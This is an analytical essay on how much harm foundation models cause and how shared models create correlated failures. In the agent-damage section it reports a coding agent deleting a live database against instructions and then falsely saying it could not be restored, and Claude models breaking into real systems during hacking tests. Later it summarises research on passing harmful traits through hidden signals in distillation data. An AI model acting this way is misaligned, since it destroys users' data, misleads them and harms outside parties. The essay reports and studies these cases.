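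In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% had conversations with possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users then, so these shares come to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. OpenAI cautioned that such rare conversations are hard to detect and count. The figures also don't show that ChatGPT caused the distress. About 5% of American adults report having seriously considered suicide in the past year, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many such users. Still, the estimates show that even a small flaw in how a model handles these conversations reaches many people at risk.

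Loneliness is more common, and researchers can study it with surveys. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. The researchers stressed that this may be because lonely people are more likely to turn to AI. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being. Following people over time gives better evidence than a single survey, but only 439 of the 1,182 original participants answered the second survey, and other changes in their lives could explain the result.

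Experiments, which can separate cause from correlation, have found small average effects on users' wellbeing. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), a month-long trial found that a relationship-seeking model had no discernible effect on users' emotional or social health. People who discussed emotional issues with AI ended up slightly worse off (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness (β = −0.10, *p* = 0.03) and increased the time people spent with others. Most participants used AI mainly for work, and some asked other people for help they would otherwise have got from ChatGPT.

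Neither trial can resolve the claims in the lawsuits. If a chatbot caused a crisis in one of every 100,000 users, a trial with 625 participants would almost certainly include no such case, and even one would barely change the average result.

### Unequal treatment

An applicant whom a model scores lower than an equally qualified rival usually has no way to find out. Researchers therefore borrow a method from studies of human employers, giving a model the same application many times, changing only a detail such as the name, and comparing the ratings. The ratings can differ because the training text links certain names or ways of speaking with certain jobs and traits, and the model reproduces those links even when nobody mentions race or sex.

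In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) showed language models short texts in African American English and in standard American English and asked for judgments about the speaker. In a hypothetical trial where the text was the only evidence, the models convicted speakers of African American English 68.7% of the time and speakers of standard American English 62.1% of the time. In a hypothetical murder case, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of speakers of African American English and 22.8% of the others. When the researchers asked directly about Black people, newer models gave favorable descriptions. Training on human preferences had apparently suppressed open prejudice without removing the prejudice against the dialect.

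Tests with job applications give more mixed results. For *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 invented résumés. The models generally scored women higher than men with the same qualifications, and Black men lower than white men. The differences corresponded to about one to three percentage points in the chance of being hired, which is similar to the racial gap among human recruiters. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large US Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications and found that distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points.

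Newer models that appear unbiased in a simple test can still discriminate in a more realistic one. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested models including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With a bare prompt, a short instruction against discrimination kept the ratings nearly even. When they added a real company's name, a description of its culture and a demand to be selective, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favor of Black and female candidates. Post-training has evidently reversed some biases without making the models reliably neutral. The experiments show a tendency under specific conditions but don't measure how many people lost a job because of it, and an employer may use a model only to summarize applications. If many employers rely on the same model, though, its bias may disadvantage the same applicant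 at all of them.

### Damage by AI agents

In an AI agent, the model writes a command, ordinary software runs it, and the result goes back to the model, which writes the next command. An error that would produce a bad sentence in a chat can delete a file in an agent, and the agent may run several more commands before anyone checks the results.

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's AI agent when it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. He had told it to make no changes. The agent then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. Later that year a user of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, reported that its agent had wiped an entire drive when he asked it to clear a temporary folder. Human programmers make such mistakes too, and backups often limit the damage. The two cases show that ordinary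 use of agents can destroy data, but not how often this happens.

More serious incidents took place in 2026 during tests of models' hacking skills. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) described four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models were partly responsible because they had discounted signs that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

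These tests were designed to encourage attacks, so they are poor evidence of how an agent behaves when it books a flight or edits a spreadsheet. But they show that a testing error can harm companies that never agreed to take part, and that the problem isn't limited to one developer's models.

### Lower error rates and greater use

Models have become more accurate. OpenAI reported at GPT-5's release in August 2025 that, on typical ChatGPT questions with web search, GPT-5's answers were about 45% less likely to contain a factual error than GPT-4o's. With extended reasoning, they were about 80% less likely to contain one than answers from o3, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model. In October, OpenAI reported that an update had cut unsatisfactory replies in mental health conversations by 65% to 80%. Outside research by the States United Democracy Center (2026) also noted improvements in chatbots'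 answers about elections, although the chatbots still directed voters to official state websites less than half the time.

Total harm can rise even when a model makes fewer errors per answer. Let *N* be the number of answers that people rely on, *e* the share that are wrong, and *c* the share of wrong answers that someone catches in time. The number of errors that get through is *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*). Suppose people rely on 100 million answers, 10% are wrong, and users catch 80% of the errors. Then 2 million errors get through. If a better model halves the error rate to 5%, but use triples and users, now more trusting, catch only half the errors, 7.5 million get through.

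The figures in this example are invented, but *N* is certainly growing. ChatGPT's weekly users rose by about a third between February and early December 2026, so if each person asked as many questions as before, the error rate had to fall by a quarter to keep the number of errors constant. It may well have fallen by more. The trend in *c* is harder to determine, partly because people who rely on a model may lose the skill to check it. The harm per error can also change as users move from asking questions to letting agents act for them. Greater use also produces more correct answers, so total harm can rise even as people become better off overall.

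## How much harm there is and how much of it the models caused

Premise 1 is that foundation models already do significant harm. A harm can be significant because it ruins one person's life, because it reaches many people, or because it outweighs what people gain from the product. The cases so far are enough to establish the first kind. A girl whose classmates share a fake nude picture of her has been seriously harmed, however rare such cases are. Establishing the other two requires counting cases, comparing them with what would have happened without the models, and estimating the benefits.

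### What the incident counts measure

Two public collections try to count harms from AI. The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, covers "harms or near harms" from all kinds of AI. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors decide whether AI was sufficiently involved. The database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026*. By mid-November 2026, its entries were numbered up to 1,828.

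The other collection belongs to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and is largely automatic. A commercial service scans more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, OpenAI's models then sort the AI-related events into incidents (which involve actual harm), hazards (which could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated events. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,533 incidents and hazards on 1 December 2026, up from about 17,629 in mid-September, an increase of roughly 24 a day.

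The OECD's total is so much larger partly because it includes things that haven't happened. The entries for 1 December include a warning from Denmark's central bank and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre into orbit. Two entries appear to cover the same breach of Canadian government networks, and one of them also covers a test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network. The OECD doesn't verify the news reports, and it acknowledges that late articles about an event are likely to be recorded as a separate event.

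Human editors can avoid some of these errors, but the count then depends on where they look. Atherton (2026) writes in *AI Incident Roundup* that he noticed reports of fake videos around Kosovo's election and searched back through the local news for more. As a result, 14 of the 25 entries on political influence added to the database between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

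Entries also vary enormously in size, though each counts as one incident. One covers a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly took at least NT$900 million (US$28 million) from more than 20,000 people. Another covers scammers who used a fake picture of a Florida couple's missing puppy to ask for a vet's fee.

### Why the counts rise

The number of reported incidents can't show on its own whether AI use is becoming more or less harmful, because it equals *U* × *h* × *r*, where *U* is the number of times people use AI, *h* is the chance of harm per use, and *r* is the share of harms that get reported. The AI Incident Database's yearly count rose by 55% from 2024 to 2025, while ChatGPT's weekly users rose from about 300 million in December 2024 to 800 million in October 2025. If all AI use grew that fast and *r* stayed the same, *h* fell by about 40%. But if *r* halved, perhaps because chatbot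 errors were no longer news, *h* rose by about 17%.

The OECD has tried to correct for press attention by comparing incidents with all news about AI. *AI Incidents Analysis and Trends* (2026), a talk by its team in January, reported that incidents were rising in number but stable as a share of AI-related events. The monitor's website now describes the share as falling. This is limited evidence against a surge in harm, because AI news also covers product launches and share prices. Press attention also shifts between subjects. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the reports into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share of coverage while others come and go or decline.

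Most harms probably never reach a newspaper. In 2025, the FBI received about 60 times as many AI-related complaints as the AI Incident Database had entries for the whole world. Companies also have a reason to keep quiet about their failures. In a survey of business leaders by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, 8% of organisations reported AI incidents in 2025, the same share as in 2024. If that rate held for 10,000 companies, 800 would have had an incident. So the databases almost certainly miss most harmful events. Their rising totals also don't prove that AI is becoming more harmful.

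### Cases that involve other kinds of AI

Many of the best-known AI scandals did not involve foundation models. Amazon's experimental hiring tool, which the AI Incident Database lists on its *Enterprise AI systems* page, learned between 2014 and 2017 from a decade of résumés, reportedly mostly men's, and could only score job applicants. COMPAS, which American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend, applies a statistical formula to a questionnaire and criminal records. The sepsis alarm that the medical records company Epic sold to American hospitals, which missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis in a 2021 study, was not a foundation model either. These cases are good evidence that automated scoring can hurt people, but they don't support premise 1, because none of the three systems could be adapted to a wide range of other tasks.

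The databases mix foundation models with other AI systems. Of the 148 entries that Atherton lists for May to July 2026, 18 concern robotaxis, delivery robots and other systems in the physical world, and several more involve facial recognition. Deepfakes are harder to sort, because both foundation models and face-swapping programs can make them. Making deepfake videos is the most common purpose of the AI systems in MIT's machine classification of the database.

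### One fraud, three marginal harms

Marginal harm is *H*₁ − *H*₀, where *H*₁ is the harm in the world as it is and *H*₀ is the harm in an otherwise similar world without foundation models. Investigators can observe only *H*₁. The FBI's count of losses, for example, is a partial estimate of *H*₁ for one country and one kind of harm.

Suppose a swindler sells shares in a company that doesn't exist. On his own he can keep up 100 conversations a month, and two people each send him $5,000. If he uses a chatbot only to correct his spelling and the same two people pay, the chatbot's marginal harm is zero, even though the police may well record that he used AI.

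Now suppose the chatbot drafts his replies, so he can keep up 300 conversations and six people pay. The marginal harm is four victims and $20,000, or two-thirds of the total, but nobody can tell which four of the six would have kept their money without it. Finally, suppose he uses the chatbot to defraud people in Japanese, which he doesn't speak. The model made this fraud possible, so all the Japanese losses look like marginal harm, but one should still subtract whatever he would have stolen at home in the same hours and whatever other swindlers would have taken from the same victims.

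Marginal harm is also a poor guide to blame. The Japanese fraud needed both the swindler and the model, but the model's help does not make the swindler less guilty. The model's provider might still have been careless even if the swindler had been able to commit the fraud without it.

### Kapoor and colleagues' method, and the trouble with baselines

The usual method for estimating what a model adds comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, who adapted it from computer security to assess the misuse of downloadable models. It has six steps:

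1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without the models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that the models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found six of the analyses incomplete. They judged that none of the six was enough on its own to show an added risk, but didn't conclude that the six were wrong.

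Kapoor and colleagues also assessed two threats themselves. They judged the marginal risk from hacking to be low. Hackers and defenders had both used automated tools to find weaknesses in software long before language models, and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded in using downloadable models for this. They judged the marginal risk from fake sexual images to be considerable and the defences weak. Such images had a long history, and one bot on the messaging service Telegram had already produced more than 100,000 of them with older techniques. But people could retrain the new image generators to depict a particular person, and run them on a laptop or even a phone.

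The judgement about software looks less convincing now. It depended on the assumption that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Since then, AI agents have broken into real companies' systems during tests, and the OECD monitor's entries for December 2026 include a report from the American cybersecurity agency CISA that hackers have used AI agent tools against federal agencies and critical infrastructure. We still don't know how many of those attacks would have happened anyway.

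Most later criticism concerns the choice of baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) favours measuring marginal risk for dangers that existed before AI, but recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% increase in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% increase in deaths from shark attacks. It also points out that companies could use as their baseline either a world without AI or one that already contains their competitors' models.

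The choice of baseline can make a large difference. Suppose 1,000 people a year fall victim to some crime, and each of ten successive models adds 50 more. The developer of the tenth can truthfully report that it raised the number of victims by about 3% compared with the models already on the market, although the ten models together raised it by half. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this problem and finds developers inconsistent about which baseline they use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares the process to boiling a frog. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* adds that accidents such as bad health advice tend to increase with the number of users, so a company that relaxes its safeguards because others have done so probably adds to the total harm. A forum post called *Marginal Risk is BS* objects on moral grounds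 that "everyone else is doing it" is a poor excuse for endangering people's lives.

Marginal harm can still be a useful idea, because these objections mostly apply to comparing one new model with its rivals. Premise 1 is about foundation models as a group, so the right comparison is with a world without any of them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) makes roughly this comparison. It estimates the risk without language models from historical frequencies, case studies and expert opinion, then estimates what the models add. But crime would have changed since 2022 even without chatbots, so the historical record gets less useful every year.

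### Case reports, surveys and experiments

A well-documented case can prove that a harm is possible and often show how it happened. In a fraud, for example, the messages and bank transfers may show what part a fake video played. But even many such cases can't establish how often harm occurs, because nobody collects the uses that went well.

Surveys of victims can find harms that nobody reported. They are less reliable for rare harms, because a few mistaken answers can greatly inflate the estimate. In the ten-country survey, 2.2% of respondents said that someone had generated intimate images of them. If 1% of non-victims had said yes by mistake, almost half of the apparent victims would be errors. Surveys also can't establish what would have happened without the model.

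Controlled experiments can show whether a model caused a harm, because they randomly assign people to use it or not, but trials as small as those on loneliness miss rare harms. If a harm affects a share *p* of users, the probability that a trial of *n* people includes no case of it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*. A trial of 625 people with no cases therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only harms that affect more than about one user in 200. A harm just below that limit would affect nearly 6 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. Ruling out a harm to one user in 100,000 would take a trial of about 300,000 people with no cases.

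### Small averages and severe harms

A sceptic can accept every case so far and still deny that the harm is significant. The FBI's AI-related complaints come to about one for every 15,000 Americans. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked people in the US how much they would need to be paid to give up generative AI for a month, and estimated from the answers that it was worth $97 billion to Americans in 2024. The reported fraud losses of 2025 are less than 1% of that. Bengio and colleagues, who write about risk, also acknowledge that the models are already useful in healthcare, science and education. In the study of doctors' questions, doing nothing carried a higher risk of severe harm than following any model's advice, despite the models' errors.

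I think this argument succeeds against the claim that foundation models do more harm than good overall.

It is much weaker against premise 1, because the people who gain and the people who suffer are often different. A pensioner who loses her savings to a scammer using a cloned voice doesn't benefit when a stranger programs faster. A schoolgirl shown in a fake nude picture may never have used an image generator. Economists sometimes call a change an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, but in these cases the winners almost never compensate them.

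*Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues, 2024) adds that the negative effects of AI fall disproportionately on marginalised communities. It reviews 167 papers published up to 2023 and sorts the harms into 14 categories. The review is better evidence of what researchers worried about than of how often each harm occurred, and its claim about marginalised communities covers AI systems in general, not only foundation models.

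Adding up all the benefits and harms also obscures the fact that society can keep some uses without others. It can have the programming help without the undressing tool, as X showed when it restricted Grok. The benefits of one use therefore can't justify a harm from another that the provider could easily have prevented. Benefits count for more when they are hard to separate from the harms, as with a medical chatbot whose good and bad advice comes from the same model.

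### Established, probable and unproven harms

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act early, they may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, the harm may come first. The models also change quickly, so a provider may have replaced a model by the time a year-long study of it appears. "Unproven" below therefore means that nobody has shown large marginal harm, though it may exist.

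Forged sexual images are the clearest case of established, widespread harm. People made them before, but the number Grok produced in 11 days and the number of child abuse images charities have counted are far higher than most people could have made with older tools. Invented court citations are also an established harm. Judges have identified them in more than 2,000 cases, and lawyers seldom made up precedents before they had chatbots. These citations usually waste time and money, so the harm is common but mostly moderate.

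Foundation models have probably caused a large amount of harm from fraud that would not have happened without them. The victims and losses are real, and software that lets one criminal handle more conversations very likely produces more victims, but no one has measured how many more. The models have probably also added a lot of harm from cyberattacks, though the amount of damage is less certain. They have probably made some heavy users slightly lonelier too.

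Harm from models' medical and voting advice remains unproven at scale. Tests have shown that the answers contain errors, but not how many patients or voters ended up worse off than they would have been with a search engine or no advice. It is also unproven that models' biased ratings of job applicants have increased discrimination. Human recruiters show racial gaps of about the same size, so replacing them with a model could reduce or increase discrimination.

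The evidence on suicide and delusions is the hardest to grade, because people have died but the chatbots' part in their deaths is disputed. Harm at scale is therefore unproven, but if chatbots caused one extra death a year for every 10 million of ChatGPT's weekly users, that would be 120 deaths a year. AI agents have caused damage in individual cases, but damage at scale is also unproven, since nobody publishes how many agent runs end in damage or how often people doing the same work delete the wrong files.

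## How many applications come to depend on one model

Premise 2 is that many applications share the same few models. The cost of training makes this likely, and companies' spending in 2026 is consistent with it. Counting the leading developers understates how much applications have in common, because rival models can run in the same data centre and one model may have been trained on another's answers.

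### Why so few companies train leading models

Developers pay to train a model before they earn anything from it, but answering each additional question costs them very little. A developer that spends $500 million on training has to recover 50 cents from each answer if it sells a billion answers, but only half a cent if it sells 100 billion. A newcomer with few customers can't match the leader's price without losing money. Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can serve it more cheaply than several could.

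Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argued that the market for the most capable models tends toward concentration, partly because one company can make several models for different uses more cheaply than several companies can make one each, and because newcomers have to compete for scarce chips, data and researchers. They expected intense competition among less capable models, but thought the top of the market might end up with a single producer or a small number. By 2026 it had a small number.

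### Market shares in 2026

The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimates in *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* that Anthropic receives 55% of what companies spend on language models through APIs, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. A year earlier the shares were 40%, 27% and 21%. The chance that two randomly picked dollars of this spending go to the same provider, calculated by squaring the shares and adding them, rose from about 28% to about 41%.

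The figures draw on a September survey of nearly 400 American business decision-makers, according to 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic. Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, surveyed 100 executives of large companies and put OpenAI first, with about 56% of spending on models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*. So each investor's survey put a company it had invested in at the top. The surveys were months apart and covered different firms, which may explain some of the gap. I wouldn't put much trust in either ranking, but both surveys found a market with few sellers.

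The market looks more evenly divided when measured by customers instead of dollars. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that among American businesses that use the payments company Ramp, 44.8% paid Anthropic in October 2026 and 40.6% paid OpenAI. Only 56.8% paid for any AI, so at least 28.6%, or half of the paying businesses, must have paid both companies. Even these businesses may lack a backup, since a firm may use Claude for programming and ChatGPT for office work, with no plan for moving either job to the other model. Kharazian also found that 1% of businesses account for 80% of the revenue going to OpenAI and Anthropic, so shares of spending mostly reflect a few very heavy users.

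The ranking changes again for the platforms on which companies build AI agents. Of the 162 companies that named a main platform in an August survey, 33% named OpenAI's, 24% Google's and 11% Anthropic's (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*).

The use of downloadable models is the main evidence against concentration. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to hundreds of models, measures use in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. In *State of AI, 2026* (2026), it reports that downloadable models handled 78% of its tokens in late November, up from 31% a year earlier. Closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending on OpenRouter. Menlo estimates that, at American companies, downloadable models account for only 19% of use and 4% of spending. OpenRouter's customers can compare prices before each request,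 so they probably switch to cheaper models more readily than a large company with a contract.

Spending on downloadable models is concentrated. By 岳's account of the Menlo figures, 61% goes to Kimi, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, 15% to DeepSeek, 11% to GLM, 7% to Meta's Llama and 3% to Alibaba's Qwen. Two dollars of this spending, picked at random, would go to the same model family about 41% of the time. Customers can often choose between several companies that run the same downloadable model. This protects them if one company's service breaks down, but not if the model's weights have a flaw, because every company runs the same weights.

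None of these figures is a count of applications. A company that pays Anthropic a million dollars may run one application or a thousand, and a single application may use several models. The shares make premise 2 very plausible for companies in general, but a hospital or a bank can't use them to work out which of its own programs would fail together.

### What applications can share

Two applications can have more in common than a model, or have different models and still share something else.

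| Shared component | Example of a fault | What else it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model misreads a certain kind of question | Other applications of the same model, including downloaded copies |
| Training data | Thousands of web pages repeat a false claim | Rival models that learned from those pages |
| Safety training | The model refuses harmless questions about medicines | Models whose developers used similar rules and examples |
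| Provider's service | The provider's machines stop, or an update changes the answers | Every application that sends requests to that service |
| Cloud | A data centre loses its power or network | Rival providers that rent machines there, and ordinary software |
| Chips | A chip or its control software contains an error | Any model that runs on those chips |

When the service, the cloud or the chips fail, applications usually stop answering, and people notice within minutes. Faults in the weights, the data or the safety training are harder to spot because the application keeps running but gives wrong answers.

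Brand names hide much of this dependence. Suppose the electricity supplier with the help-desk chatbot buys a second chatbot from another software firm as a backup. The two products have different names, prices and sales staff, but both firms may send their requests to the same model provider. If they do, an outage at that provider would stop both chatbots. To find this out beforehand, the supplier would have to ask both firms which model they use, where it runs, and whether they have changed it since signing the contract.

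The problem matters to insurers because they lose heavily when claims they thought were independent arrive together. On 23 November 2026, Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published *The AI Resilience Challenge*. *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) describes the report's two routes to joint losses. "Concentration" means that organisations rely on the same provider, model or infrastructure, so one disruption affects them all. "Correlation" means that separate systems fail in similar ways because they have similar data, designs or decision rules, even without a common provider. (In the wider statistical sense, both produce correlated failures.) The second route is harder for an insurer to see because there may be no outage, only similar complaints and lawsuits at unrelated companies.

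The researchers sorted AI risks into four zones according to how well people understand them and how far the losses could spread. The first contains limited losses with clear causes, which ordinary insurance can in principle cover. The second contains events such as an outage at a shared provider, which has a clear cause but affects many companies at once. The third contains errors so hard to understand that nobody can say who is liable, and the fourth contains systemic risks whose scale and causes are very hard to determine in advance. The researchers treat insurability as a test of whether a risk is still manageable, with rising premiums and new exclusions as possible warning signs. Cueto adds that, as of August, insurers were mostly clarifying how existing cyber policies apply to AI rather than adding exclusions, so by that test they weren't yet alarmed.

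The report is better evidence that such dependencies exist than of how much damage they do. It rests on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives, and doesn't measure how often AI systems fail together or what this costs, as Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) points out. It advises companies to trace their dependencies beyond their direct suppliers and to test whether they can switch to an alternative or keep essential work going without the AI. This advice doesn't depend on the missing numbers. Swiss Re's *AI adoption is reshaping the risk landscape* (2026) also treats reliance on a small number of cloud and AI companies as a systemic risk.

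### Models trained on other models' answers

Models from different companies can also derive from the same model, because some developers train their own model, the student, on answers from a stronger one, the teacher. This technique, called distillation, is much cheaper than paying experts to write the answers. If the teacher keeps giving the wrong dose for a medicine, the student learns the wrong dose too, unless the developer notices and removes those answers.

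In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (September 2026), the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on a huge scale since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation legitimate in itself but objected to the companies' use of proxies and shared subscriptions to get around the American developers' terms and regional restrictions. According to the agencies, the companies took billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Moonshot allegedly used GPT-4o to train its Kimi K2 model and "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

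The agencies say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, months after R1. DeepSeek released later versions of V3, so the agencies may be wrong only about the dates.

If the main accusation is right, downloadable Chinese models are less diverse than their names suggest. Four of the six accused companies make Kimi, DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen, which together receive about nine-tenths of American companies' spending on downloadable models. A business that uses Claude and keeps Kimi K3 as a spare would then have a backup trained partly on Claude's answers. It would still be protected if Anthropic's machines stopped, because Kimi runs elsewhere, but less well protected against a wrong answer that Kimi had learned from Claude. Kimi would also have learned from other data, so only testing both models on the same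 questions can show how often they make the same mistakes.

A student may even pick up traits that don't appear in the teacher's answers. Cloud and colleagues reported such "subliminal learning" in 2025. They instructed a teacher model to love a certain animal, such as cats, and then had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a student on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it chose cats more often than before. They also passed on a tendency to give harmful answers in this way, using training data in which a developer would find nothing to remove, even after reading every line.

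The effect looks too fragile to be a major cause of shared faults. Cloud and colleagues found it when teacher and student started from the same or closely matched base models, which would rule out most transfers between rival companies. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, then traced it to LoRA, a training method that saves computing by leaving the original weights unchanged and learning a small adjustment to them. In one of their experiments, a Qwen model's mentions of wolves rose from 8.9% of answers to 50.4% when it had the same standing instructions in training and testing, but only to 12.9% when the test left those instructions out. The effect weakened if the adjustment was too small or too large, and it vanished when they retrained all the weights. They couldn't examine OpenAI's training service, where Cloud and colleagues had found the effect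 reliably. For now, the wrong answers that a student copies openly are a much stronger reason for concern than hidden signals in numbers.

### One model in a system and in its backup

In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, the Stanford report that introduced the term "foundation model", Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) worried about the spread of a few models into many applications. They recognized that any improvement to a shared model can benefit everything built on it, but every application may also inherit its defects.

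Their argument about catastrophic failure starts with how a model learns. The model picks up statistical associations from its training data, and these can break down in a situation unlike that data. Separate programs doing separate jobs will probably fail on different occasions. But if the same model does several critical jobs, one unfamiliar situation may cause it to fail in all of them, and also in the "failsafes" that were supposed to catch the failure.

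Suppose the operator of an electricity grid uses one model to forecast demand, choose which power stations to start, and check the plan for dangers. During an unusual cold spell, the model forecasts too little demand, so the plan starts too few stations. The safety check relies on the same associations as the forecast, so it treats the low forecast as normal and fails when the plan does.

A backup gives much less protection if it shares even a small part of its risk with the main system. If each fails on 1% of days and the failures are independent, both fail on one day in 10,000. If a tenth of each one's risk comes from something they share, both fail on about one day in 925. The backup still helps, but the shared risk makes it more than ten times as likely to be down when the main system fails.

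Bommasani and colleagues offered this as a warning about future systems and had no case of it to report. They also weakened the warning by noting that small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change how well a model does a task, and that nobody knew how far different adaptations of one model share the same inner mechanisms. A checker with different instructions may therefore catch a mistake that the same model made as a planner. The operator would have to test both on the same difficult cases to know whether the checker is an independent safeguard.

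### A hundred applications with one shared component

Suppose 100 applications each fail on 1% of days, like the chatbots in the earlier example. If they fail independently, ten or more will fail on the same day only about once in 13 million days, which is the 36,000 years given in that example.

Now suppose a tenth of each application's risk comes from a shared component that fails on 0.1% of days and causes all 100 to fail. Their other faults remain independent. Each application still fails on 1% of days, so the average is still one failure a day. But all 100 now fail together about once every 1,000 days, or two years and nine months.

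The variance measures how widely the daily number of failures is spread around its average. Let *N* be the number of applications and *p* the chance that any one of them fails on a given day. Count each application as 1 on a day when it fails and 0 otherwise. The variance of each count is *p*(1 − *p*). Two applications whose failures have correlation *ρ* have a covariance of *ρp*(1 − *p*). The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances plus the covariance for every ordered pair, and there are *N*(*N* − 1) such pairs. So

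Variance = *Np*(1 − *p*) + *N*(*N* − 1)*ρp*(1 − *p*) = *Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*].

*ρ* is the correlation between the failures of any two applications. The shared component has a 0.001 chance of failing, which would take both down. Otherwise, each fails independently with a chance of about 0.009, so the total chance that both fail is about 0.00108. If all failures were independent, it would be *p*², or 0.0001. The difference, 0.00098, is the covariance. Dividing it by *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.0099, gives a correlation of about 0.099.

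Because the formula multiplies the correlation by 99, even a correlation as small as 0.099 raises the variance from 0.99 to about 10.7. An insurer that covers all 100 applications is about as well diversified as one that covers nine independent applications. Adding thousands more with the same correlation would never make it better diversified than an insurer with about ten independent applications.

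The variance matters if damage grows faster than the number of failures. Suppose the damage on a day with *k* failures is *k*². That would be roughly right if all the failed applications needed the same repair team, because twice as many failures would leave twice as many customers waiting about twice as long. The expected value of *k*², which equals the variance plus the square of the average, is 1.99 if the failures are independent and 11.7 with the shared component. One day in 1,000 accounts for 10 of that 11.7.

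A record without a joint failure is therefore weak evidence of safety. Someone who watched these applications for two years would have a 48% chance of never seeing one, and in that case would conclude that they fail one or two at a time.

If every failure rate halves, including the shared component's, expected damage falls to about 5.65, which is still nearly three times the figure for independent applications with twice the failure rate. Halving only the shared component's rate lowers expected damage to about 6.7. Because this one change brings most of the benefit, a company with a limited budget should improve the shared component first.

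The correlation between failures doesn't determine how likely all 100 applications are to fail together. Suppose they instead used ten unrelated models, with ten applications on each, and every failure came from a model. The expected value of *k*² would be 10.9, almost as bad as with the shared component. But all 100 would fail together only if all ten models broke down on the same day, which would practically never happen. If society can cope with ten failed applications but not with 100, ten unrelated models are far safer than one shared component, even though the average damage is about the same. Market shares alone are not enough to tell these two cases apart.

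### When sharing is still better

These calculations assume that the quality of the models stays the same, but if a hundred companies each trained their own model, each would have a hundredth of the money and the models would be worse. A provider with many customers also hears about flaws sooner, and can fix a hosted model for all of them at once. Vipra and Korinek add that fierce competition may push developers to release products too quickly and neglect safety research, so developers in a more concentrated market could be more careful.

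If damage is proportional to the number of failures, sharing a model reduces expected damage whenever it lowers the average failure rate. If damage grows with the square of the number of failures, sharing has to lower the rate by a large amount. In the example, expected damage would match the 1.99 of separate models only if every failure rate, including the shared component's, fell by about 82%. Each application would then fail on 0.18% of days.

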